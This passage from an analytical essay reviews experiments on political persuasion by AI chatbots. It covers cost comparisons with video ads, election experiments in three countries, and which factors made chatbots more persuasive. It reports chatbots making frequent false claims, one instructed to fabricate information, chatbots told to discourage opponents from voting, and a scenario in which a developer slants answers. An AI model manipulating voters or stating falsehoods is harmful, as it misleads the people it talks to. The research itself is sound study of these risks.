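Across the three policies, the two methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did better by 0.06 of a point. A conversation could last up to 500 seconds, so the chatbot needed several minutes of a person's attention to match less than a minute of video. This experiment had no follow-up survey, so it can't show whether the effects of the shorter videos last.

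Participants who started on the other side of an issue were paid to talk with the chatbot or watch the advertisement. In both cases, they moved at least as far on the five-point scale as the full sample, probably partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

### Who answers an invitation to chat

The team bought advertisements on Meta to find out how many people outside a survey panel would talk to a political chatbot. The first trial, in February 2025, offered no payment. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts, and 650 people clicked. Only 55 of them wrote to the chatbot, or about one in 264 accounts reached.

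The next month, the team offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw this advertisement, 248 took the survey, 102 wrote at least one statement to the chatbot, and 73 wrote at least two. The payment roughly tripled the response rate, to about one viewer in 81. In the median conversation, the person wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument.

People may answer such an advertisement for reasons other than being open to persuasion. Someone who clicks on an invitation to discuss tuition for undocumented immigrants may already feel strongly about immigration, and in Zaller's model such people are the most likely to receive a message and the least likely to accept it. Others may have wanted only the dollar. The researchers compared transcripts and found that participants from Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited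 through Meta. The effect measured on Prolific may therefore overstate the effect on people a campaign could recruit through such advertisements.

### From 5 percentage points to $48

Chen and colleagues base their cost estimate on an effect of 5 percentage points, which they describe as the increase in support for in-state tuition about a month later. In their detailed results, that increase is about 7 points, and 5 is closer to the average across the three questions in the first experiment. Using 7 would lower the estimates for chatbots and videos by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change which is cheaper.

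The unpaid Meta trial cost $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about $0.05, for a total of $3.68 per conversation. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce an extra supporter, each extra supporter costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Meta, with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
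| Meta, without payment | $3.68 | $74 |

The Meta figures count any conversation in which the person wrote at least one statement. Someone who wrote only one statement probably didn't get the full treatment that the median Prolific participant, who wrote four messages, did. Counting only conversations with two or more statements raises the cost per persuaded voter in the paid trial from $53 to about $73.

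For video, the researchers used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners said 1,000 views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. The researchers again started from a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, but reduced it to 1% of that, or 0.05 percentage points, because people pay less attention at home than in a survey. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

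On these figures, chatbots cost between half and three-quarters as much as advertising per voter persuaded. The team still concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, because advertising is easier to scale up. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. A month of advertising on YouTube could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters.

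The comparison with Meta is less favourable to this conclusion. By the team's own calculation, showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two statements, and 57,000 extra supporters. That is about 0.044% of the people reached, while the video persuades 0.05% of its viewers. So if the video really loses 99% of its effect, the chatbot scales almost as well per person reached. Advertising clearly scales better only if it loses less than that, and then it would also cost less than $100 per persuaded voter. (The 57,000 may be too high in any case, since people tend to respond more readily to a university, which ran these advertisements, than to other organisations.)

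### The 1% assumption

The figure of 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The team told them about a video that raised support by 16 points immediately after people watched it in an experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day later if people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

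Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge that this could overstate what chatbots achieve, and they describe the calculation as a "bounding exercise". Assuming the best for chatbots and the worst for advertising may be useful for estimating how cheap chatbot persuasion could possibly be by comparison, but it makes the $48 a limit rather than a likely price.

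The table below applies the same range of assumptions to both methods as a sensitivity check, to show how much the answer depends on them. It is not a new estimate of the cost of chatbots. The experts gave their opinions only on video advertisements, so there is no particular reason to prefer 14% for a conversation.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Video at 5 cents a view | Chatbot via Prolific | Chatbot via unpaid Meta ad |
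|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 60% | $2 | $80 | $123 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the video's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's cost from the top row. Within any single row, the video is far cheaper. With the median answer of 14%, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, while a chatbot costs $341 even with the cheapest recruitment.

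It may be unfair to apply the same percentage to advertisements and chatbots. An advertisement can play to someone who isn't paying attention, whereas a person who answers a chatbot has presumably read at least part of what it wrote, which is a good reason to expect a conversation to keep more of its effect. But there are also reasons to expect some loss. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, points out that a chatbot may seem more neutral in a scientific study, and that scepticism about AI could weaken its effect elsewhere. A voter in a real campaign will also hear from the other side.

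The exact loss for chatbots does not matter much, because a video that keeps slightly more than 2% of its effect costs $48 per persuaded voter, the same as a chatbot that loses none of its effect. Assuming the video keeps 14% of its effect instead of 1% is therefore enough to make it cheaper than the chatbot.

Other choices also made the video look expensive. According to Google's data, 1,000 views of such an advertisement cost between $2.70 and $8.10, much less than the practitioners' $50. At those prices, a persuaded voter costs between about $5 and $16 even if the video loses 99% of its effect, so the lower price alone would also make the video cheaper than the chatbot. The team also counted the first day of fading twice, because the experts' percentages already included that day and the team applied 1% to an effect that had faded for a month. One choice may have made the video look cheaper,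 because the lasting effect of 5 points came from the three-minute film and nobody measured how long the real advertisements' effect lasted.

The study later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih reports its estimates as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, but doesn't mention that only the video's effect had been reduced. A reader of the article could easily conclude that a campaign would save money by replacing its advertisements with a chatbot.

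### Newer models against the same kind of advertisement

The models in these experiments were soon out of date. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer ones on 19,145 people from Prolific and found that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

The comparison with advertisements comes from an August 2025 experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Overall, the chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Each chatbot did better than the video, with increases ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

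The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the effect measured in their earlier study. They reweighted that result to match the new participants, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9, and compared it with 13.6 for the chatbots. The size of the reduction is surprising, because the two samples differed only slightly on average in the characteristics used for the weighting. Without the reweighting, the chatbots would still be ahead, but by about 4 points instead of 8.

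Chen and colleagues attribute the result to recent gains in the general capabilities of language models, but their own figures give this only limited support. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, as much as the four newer models together, but the video's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect rose only from 12.5 points to 13.6.

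The two studies had different participants and gave the chatbots different instructions, so small differences between their results don't mean much. The August experiment also didn't include an older model, so it can't show that newer models are more persuasive. It does show that the tested chatbots persuaded its participants more than the video did. Chatbots and campaign advertisements are therefore no longer equally persuasive in a forced-exposure test, at least on tuition, but it isn't clear that better models are the reason.

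In November 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 without a video for comparison. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each model was much more persuasive when it argued for in-state tuition or a higher minimum wage than when it argued against them. Claude's effect was 26.2 points arguing for them and 11.8 arguing against. The models may be better at arguing for liberal policies. But only participants who opposed a policy heard the arguments for it, so Prolific's conservatives may also be easier to persuade than its liberals. An experiment that always has the chatbot argue against the participant's opinion can't separate the two explanations.

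The same difficulty affects the researchers' analysis of what the chatbots wrote. They used language models to rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies. The strategy most strongly associated with changes of opinion was the call to action, such as a suggestion that the person phone a state representative. Naming sources and giving numbers had almost no association with such changes. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative to someone who has already begun to agree, so the call to action might be a sign of a receptive listener and have little effect of its own. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

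The benchmark doesn't include a new cost estimate, and it measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. But suppose a conversation now has 1.5 times the effect of an advertisement, as the tuition results suggest, and this advantage lasts. The cheapest chatbot would then cost $32 per persuaded voter instead of $48 if it kept its full effect, or about $228 instead of $341 if it kept only 14%. An advertisement that kept 14% of its effect would still cost $7 per persuaded voter.

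### Whether exposure is the main limit

A conversation with someone recruited through Prolific costs about 48 times as much as one view of a YouTube advertisement. If both kept the same share of their effect, the conversation would have to be 48 times as persuasive to cost as little per voter persuaded. Starting from 5 points, that would mean increasing support by about 240 percentage points, when the maximum is 100. Only cheaper exposure, not better arguments, could close that gap.

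*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument more generally. It points out that the most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If an ordinary post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 1% of them, making it twice as persuasive would persuade ten more people. Showing the original post to 100,000 people would persuade 990 more, if they respond like the first thousand.

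But a campaign can't simply buy more exposure to a chatbot. Although the Meta advertisement easily reached thousands of people, only a few dozen spent any time with the chatbot, which required several minutes from each person. The number of people who see an invitation is therefore a poor measure of exposure.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure. Most people consume little political news, and the preprint predicts that this will continue even if everybody uses AI. An unlimited supply of political messages would then compete for the same small amount of attention. The preprint predicts larger effects in some other cases, such as when AI lets groups with few resources produce material they couldn't afford before, or when a government that controls AI development builds its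 own version of events into the technology.

The reply to these arguments is that chatbots already have an audience, and nobody has to pay these people to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

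An ordinary campaign can't tell somebody else's chatbot what to argue, so most of this audience is out of its reach. The company that runs the chatbot can, and it would pay only for running the model. The Yale team put that at about $0.05 per conversation, the same price they used for one view of an advertisement. If both methods kept the same share of a 5-point effect, they would then cost the same per persuaded voter, and the 48-fold difference would disappear. The high cost of exposure is therefore a reason to worry less about campaigns that have to recruit their own audience, but much less of a reason to worry less about a developer or anyone who gains control of its system. Chen and colleagues raise the danger of someone gaining that control in their benchmark.

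Even a developer would reach only the users who bring up the subject, unless its chatbot raised politics in unrelated conversations. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 2% of them ask about a certain policy in a given month. If slanted answers have a lasting effect of 5 points, 100,000 people change their minds. If only 14% of that effect survives outside a survey, the figure is 14,000. The 14% could be too high or too low. People who ask a question of their own accord may be more open to the answer than paid participants because they want to know, or less open because they want their opinion confirmed.

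*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* accepts much of the argument about exposure, including that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. Its conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which it describes as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Its follow-up survey found that the effect of talking with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If the effect of an American campaign's conversations also fell to 1.9 points, the lowest cost in the Yale calculation would rise from $48 to about $126 per person still persuaded.

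A campaign could avoid some of this loss by talking to people shortly before they vote, or more than once. Each further conversation would cost the campaign another $2.39 or more, while a developer would pay another five cents and might not need to do anything to bring the user back. The Yale team thinks chatbots will probably become more persuasive as people come to trust them over many conversations, but its experiments tested only one conversation per person.

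## Prior belief in three national elections

The Yale experiments measured opinions about policies such as college tuition, on which many people have no settled view. People's choice of president or prime minister should be harder to change. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact shortly before a general election had about zero effect on vote choice. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recorded each person's initial preference, then tried to change it with chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland.

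### A chatbot for each candidate

In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, whichever candidate the person supported. They also randomly assigned each conversation to focus on either a policy or a personal quality, such as integrity. Participants chose the policy or quality that mattered most to them and explained their views in writing, and the chatbot received these answers before the conversation began. The researchers instructed it to be positive, respectful and factual, to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The conversation had three rounds and lasted six to eight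 minutes.

In 2025 the team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections. The Canadian chatbots argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal prime minister, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The Polish chatbots argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, his nationalist opponent. All the conversations were about policy. Half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles talked with a chatbot that had the standard instructions, and the rest talked with altered versions.

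None of the three experiments had a group that talked with a neutral chatbot, so the most reliable result is the gap in final preference between people assigned to the two opposing chatbots.

| Country | Gap on the 100-point scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots, so one chatbot moved the average person by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

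In the American election, the effect was larger among likely Trump voters than among likely Harris voters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points, according to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points, but the study's regression fits the other two reports. In that regression, the gap between the chatbots was about 3.7 points for someone who started one standard deviation on Trump's side of the average, and 2.1 for someone equally far on Harris's side.

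In the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers report an effect of roughly 10 percentage points on the voting intentions of people in Canada and Poland who had planned to vote for the other candidate. The 10-point gap in the table is a different result, which measures preference among all participants. The American figure of 3.9 isn't comparable with the 10 percentage points either, because it is in points on a scale rather than a percentage of voters. On voting intentions, the two American groups ended 3.1 percentage points apart in support for Harris and 2.2 in support for Trump, while the Canadian groups ended 8.4 apart for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre.

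The Doctor Will See You Now calls the 3.9 about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is generous, because 3.9 is the result for the camp that moved most, while the figure for advertisements is presumably an average over all viewers. Using 1.4 would be fairer. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

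### A month later

The team surveyed the American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. Roughly a third of the effect persisted, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the study's referees.

That estimate compares each person's change at the follow-up with their change right after the conversation. For every point of immediate change, people were on average still 0.34 points from where they had started. But people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. Someone might move from 40 to 50 because writing about the economy reminded her of her grocery bill, and still be at 45 a month later. The calculation counts her as evidence of persistence whichever chatbot she talked to. Lin and colleagues defend the method with simulations, but in those simulations the chatbot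 causes all of the immediate change.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original gap remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The gap in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, but the gap for Trump had disappeared. It is therefore plausible that a third of the effect persisted, but the randomised evidence for this is weak. The researchers report no follow-up in Canada or Poland, where the larger effects would have made persistence easier to detect.

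### Room to move on a bounded scale

On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), a Harris supporter who starts at 2 can move at most two points towards Harris but 98 towards Trump. Science News reports that a chatbot that agreed with the participant had little effect, and this limit, called a ceiling effect, may explain why. Supporters aren't necessarily less receptive, since they may welcome every argument and still have almost no room to move on the scale.

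The answers about voting illustrate the difference. Most participants had said they were 100% certain to vote, and the chatbots could hardly affect them. Among Trump supporters who had given a lower figure, those assigned to the pro-Trump chatbot ended 4.0 points more likely to vote than those assigned to the pro-Harris one. Among Harris supporters with room to move, their own side's chatbot had an advantage of 5.2 points. So supporters did respond when the scale let them. (The attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.)

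People at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so random changes in their answers make the problem worse, as may have happened in the Shanghai experiment. In Canada, Carney supporters who had been 100% certain to vote became 1.2 points less certain after a chatbot urged them to vote.

Even without a hard limit, a bounded scale can make equally receptive people look different. Suppose that each person has an underlying leaning x, which can be any number, and reports

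support = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Now suppose a message adds 0.5 to everybody's x.

| Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 62.2 | 12.2 |
| 80 | 86.8 | 6.8 |
| 95 | 96.9 | 1.9 |

This audience is passive because the message has the same effect on everyone's leaning. The measured change still varies sixfold, so an analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that moderates are gullible and extremists are stubborn.

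The team avoided much of this difficulty in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, run with 501 people in the week before the 2024 election. People who rated their support below 20 out of 100 were assigned a chatbot that argued for the measure or a control chatbot, while those above 80 were assigned one that argued against it or a control. Nobody in these two groups heard arguments for a position they already held, and the researchers could use the control groups to measure how much answers drifted anyway. Relative to the controls, the chatbots raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 among strong supporters. Both groups could have moved across most of the scale, so a ceiling can't explain why the opponents moved further. They may have been more receptive, or the arguments for legalisation may have been stronger. People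 in the middle group talked with a chatbot for or against the measure, and support in those two conditions ended 22.7 points apart.

### Why the American effect was smaller

In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues describe the Canadian and Polish effects as two to three times the American one in some places and as an order of magnitude larger in another. The gaps reported above give a ratio of about 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the study design, because half of the American conversations were about personal qualities, and these persuaded people less. The regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for American conversations about policy and 2.0 for those about personal qualities. Counting only policy conversations lowers the ratio to about 2.6.

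To explain the rest, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so more facts added little. Several results fit this explanation. Trump voters, who heard the case for the less familiar candidate, moved further than Harris voters. In all the experiments, people more involved in politics moved less. Starting preferences also accounted for 94% of the variation in final preferences in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. American preferences were more spread out to begin with, which alone would raise that percentage. But Americans' final preferences were also closer to what their starting preferences predicted. By a rough calculation from the published regressions, the typical difference was about 11 points in the United States and 17 in the other two countries.

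Extreme starting positions could produce much of the same pattern, even if Americans were no better informed. In the example with leanings, a message that moves someone from 20 to 29 moves someone who starts at 5 by only three points. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to measure how much people already knew about the candidates, but their list of what they recorded beforehand doesn't include this.

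Differences between the samples are another possible explanation. All the participants volunteered through online panels, but the panels differed, and Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Trust in AI doesn't seem to be the reason. After the conversations it averaged about 53 out of 100 in the United States, 49 in Canada and 57 in Poland, so Canadians moved much further than Americans while trusting AI slightly less. The Massachusetts results also suggest that Americans on survey panels aren't simply hard to move. The gap in the United States was 2.9 points on the presidency, but 22.7 points among undecided and moderate participants on psychedelics, which most people had probably thought about far less.

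Timing probably doesn't explain the difference either. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion gets harder as an election approaches, but the American experiment started more than two months before the vote, and the Massachusetts one was in the final week. The Polish experiment was probably also close to its election on 18 May 2025, since the researchers added part of it in response to referees, one of whom dated his report 17 April. If timing were the main influence, the American effect should have been the largest of the three. Better chatbots in the later experiments may explain the difference. This is less likely because the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the models they used in Canada and Poland, but nobody repeated the American experiment with those models.

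Familiarity with the candidates remains the best of these explanations, but the support for it is indirect, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

### Chatbots without facts

An altered version of the chatbot that had to persuade without facts or evidence was much less persuasive. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. With another Polish version, which gave everyone the same general arguments instead of responding to the individual's views, the gap shrank by only 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

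The instructions for the version without facts also prohibited rationality, critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies". A referee called this "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what such a chatbot could meaningfully say. In the experiment, the chatbot mostly told stories. The results show that removing facts and reasoning together makes a chatbot less persuasive, but not how much of the loss comes from removing the facts.

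Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot also seemed to put off Nawrocki's own supporters, who moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues say the chatbot caused this. But supporters start near the end of the scale, where random changes are mostly towards the middle, so some of the movement may have happened whatever the chatbot said.

The chatbots often made false factual claims, especially when they argued for Trump. The team had another AI model, from Perplexity, check each message online and rate its accuracy from 0 to 100. The results imply that the pro-Harris chatbot's opening messages averaged about 88 and the pro-Trump chatbot's about 53. By the last message, the gap had narrowed, with averages of about 92 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 83 for the pro-Trump one. Twelve other models, given the same participants' opening statements, also made less accurate claims for Trump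 than for Harris. Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in the other countries too.

On a set of 207 news articles, the Perplexity model agreed with professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But campaign messages differ from news articles, and some of the published ratings seem to penalise one-sidedness as well as error. One paragraph praising Harris's openness scored 0 for being "subjective and heavily biased", and one praising Trump's integrity scored 0 for similar reasons. The 35-point difference in the opening messages may therefore partly reflect how the chatbots praised their candidates.

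Accuracy had no clear relationship with persuasion. The pro-Trump chatbot made more false claims than the opposing chatbot but was no more persuasive. The researchers didn't vary accuracy themselves, so the study can't show whether an accurate version would have been more or less persuasive.

### Unwelcome facts and parallel persuasion

Lin and colleagues present their results as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people judge evidence in a way that protects the conclusions they want, so unwelcome facts have little effect on them. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported that people rated arguments they agreed with as stronger and put more effort into rebutting arguments they disagreed with.

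The political scientist Alexander Coppock reached a very different conclusion in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). In a series of survey experiments, he found that people with opposing views who received the same information tended to shift in the same direction by similar amounts. He, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had earlier tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The ads' effects were small and differed little between Democrats and Republicans or between early and late in the campaign.

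The two sets of findings concern different outcomes, how people judge an argument and whether it changes their views, so they conflict less than they appear to. A Trump supporter can call an argument for Harris feeble, think of three objections to it, and still move from 95 to 92. Taber and Lodge were right that people judge arguments unfairly, but people may still learn something from an argument they judge unfairly. The disagreement is over whether the unfairness is strong enough to cancel or reverse the effect of the information.

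If Coppock is right, p for a given message is about the same on both sides of a political divide, and risk assessments that model the audience as passive make a smaller error than their critics would expect, at least across party lines. Matching messages to partisan groups would also gain little. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that such matching assumes groups respond differently to the same message, an assumption researchers dispute.

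The election experiments suggest that unwelcome facts can persuade. In all three countries, the chatbot's opponents moved towards its candidate, and in British experiments published the same week, people who disagreed with the chatbot moved towards its position. But the election experiments are a poor test of whether both sides move equally. In Canada and Poland, the gap between the two chatbots' effects didn't depend significantly on people's initial preferences. That is consistent with equal movement, but it could also happen if each chatbot moved its opponents 8 points towards its candidate and its supporters only 2, because the gap would still be 10 points in both camps.

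The two chatbots differed in how they affected voting intentions. The pro-Harris chatbot raised intended votes for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, with no significant difference between Harris and Trump supporters, but the confidence interval is wide enough that one group could have moved more than twice as far as the other. Coppock's claim is also about people who receive the same information, whereas these two groups received different messages, because the chatbot adapted to each person's views and had different instructions for supporters and opponents.

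A small shift wouldn't prove motivated reasoning either. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the listener who found a claim far-fetched moved by only 4 percentage points, although she had no wish for it to be false. Trump and Harris voters may have moved little because they wanted to keep their opinions or because they had already heard the arguments. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary people's motivation while holding their knowledge constant, for example by paying a random half of them for accurate answers about the candidates.

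### Volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI

Participants had signed up for surveys and agreed to talk with an AI, which many voters would refuse to do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be easier to persuade than others, and that a campaign would have great difficulty getting a candidate's opponents to open a chatbot. The finding that opponents respond to facts therefore comes from opponents who were willing to listen for several minutes.

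Sources conflict on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. According to the study's supplement, American participants were told that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". They learned only afterwards that it had been instructed to promote a candidate. If the supplement is right, many participants may have believed the AI was impartial, and the effect may depend partly on that mistake. An openly partisan chatbot might be less persuasive, especially to people who oppose its candidate.

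Participants could also have guessed what the researchers wanted and shifted their answers by a few points to please them. The version without facts helps test this, because it argued for the same candidates in the same setting. People who only wanted to be helpful should have moved about as far in response to it as to the standard version, but in Poland the gap it produced was less than a quarter as large. Politeness may account for a point or two of the Polish result, but probably not for most of it.

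## Information, tailoring and skill in experiments on conversational AI

In an experiment in Poland, a chatbot lost most of its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts, but little of it when it gave every voter the same general arguments. This suggests that the content of a message matters more than tailoring it to the recipient, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain from tailoring.

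In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for it for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The study had enough participants to measure gains of less than half a point on this scale. It included 42,357 different people, though the published total of 76,977 counts some of them more than once. The researchers randomised the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received information about the person, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

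### What made the chatbots more persuasive

| Change | Gain in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the best reply (open-source chatbots) | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the best reply (commercial chatbots) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
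| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted through models of very different sizes. The trend was clear among open-source models that all received the same further training from the researchers. Among commercial models, which developers train further in their own undisclosed ways, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although both are probably much larger than GPT-4o.

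The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its main collection of text. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but they also tried their own post-training. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open-source model, Llama-3.1-8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations had almost no effect.

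The most persuasive of the eight sets of instructions told the chatbot to supply facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the chatbot's model, training, instructions and access to personal information. Those conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations.

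### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points each, the 16.9 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which those conversations exceeded the average.

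This calculation assumes that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and a chatbot told to supply evidence may also write longer replies or sound more confident. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

An AI model with web search judged 81% of the claims to be accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instructions to use information therefore exposed users to about twice as many accurate claims and more than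 four times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the rise was so small. But across all the conditions, false claims had no detectable additional effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Chatbots told to make many claims may make false ones because they run short of true ones.

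### What a profile adds

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three tailoring strategies: signalling that a message is meant for the recipient, giving recipients feedback about themselves, and matching the content to whatever determines their behaviour. It notes that most persuasion studies simply give the model the recipient's opinion or demographic details.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether giving a chatbot personal information about people made it more persuasive. In their first study, they gave the chatbot each person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In later studies, they added nine details, including age, party and trust in AI, and either trained models on this information or let a reward model use it to choose replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. None of the methods added more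 than one point.

The researchers take this as support for theories in which people differ little in which messages work on them. People can still differ in how easy they are to persuade, but tailoring helps only when the best argument differs from group to group. Suppose argument A moves young people by 10 points and old people by 2, while argument B moves them by 8 and 1. Young people are far more receptive, but A is the better argument for both groups, so knowing a listener's age doesn't help in choosing between them. Now suppose B moves old people by 6 points instead of 1. If the groups are equally large, using B for everyone gives an average of 7 points, while using A for the young and B for the old gives 8.

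Tailoring can therefore produce only a small gain even when p differs greatly. In the same study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 overall, although part of that difference may be because they had more room to move.

Other research makes tailoring look more powerful. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it received personal data, and personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. These appear to be the same result in two forms, since raising even odds by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. The comparison was with human persuaders who had no personal data, so it combines the advantage of having the data with that of GPT-4 over a human.

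*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that messages matched to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, but that other large studies find little benefit over a strong generic prompt. A weak generic message is easier to improve on, which may explain part of the disagreement. There is also less direct evidence than concern about microtargeting might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation.

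### Four ways to argue with an American

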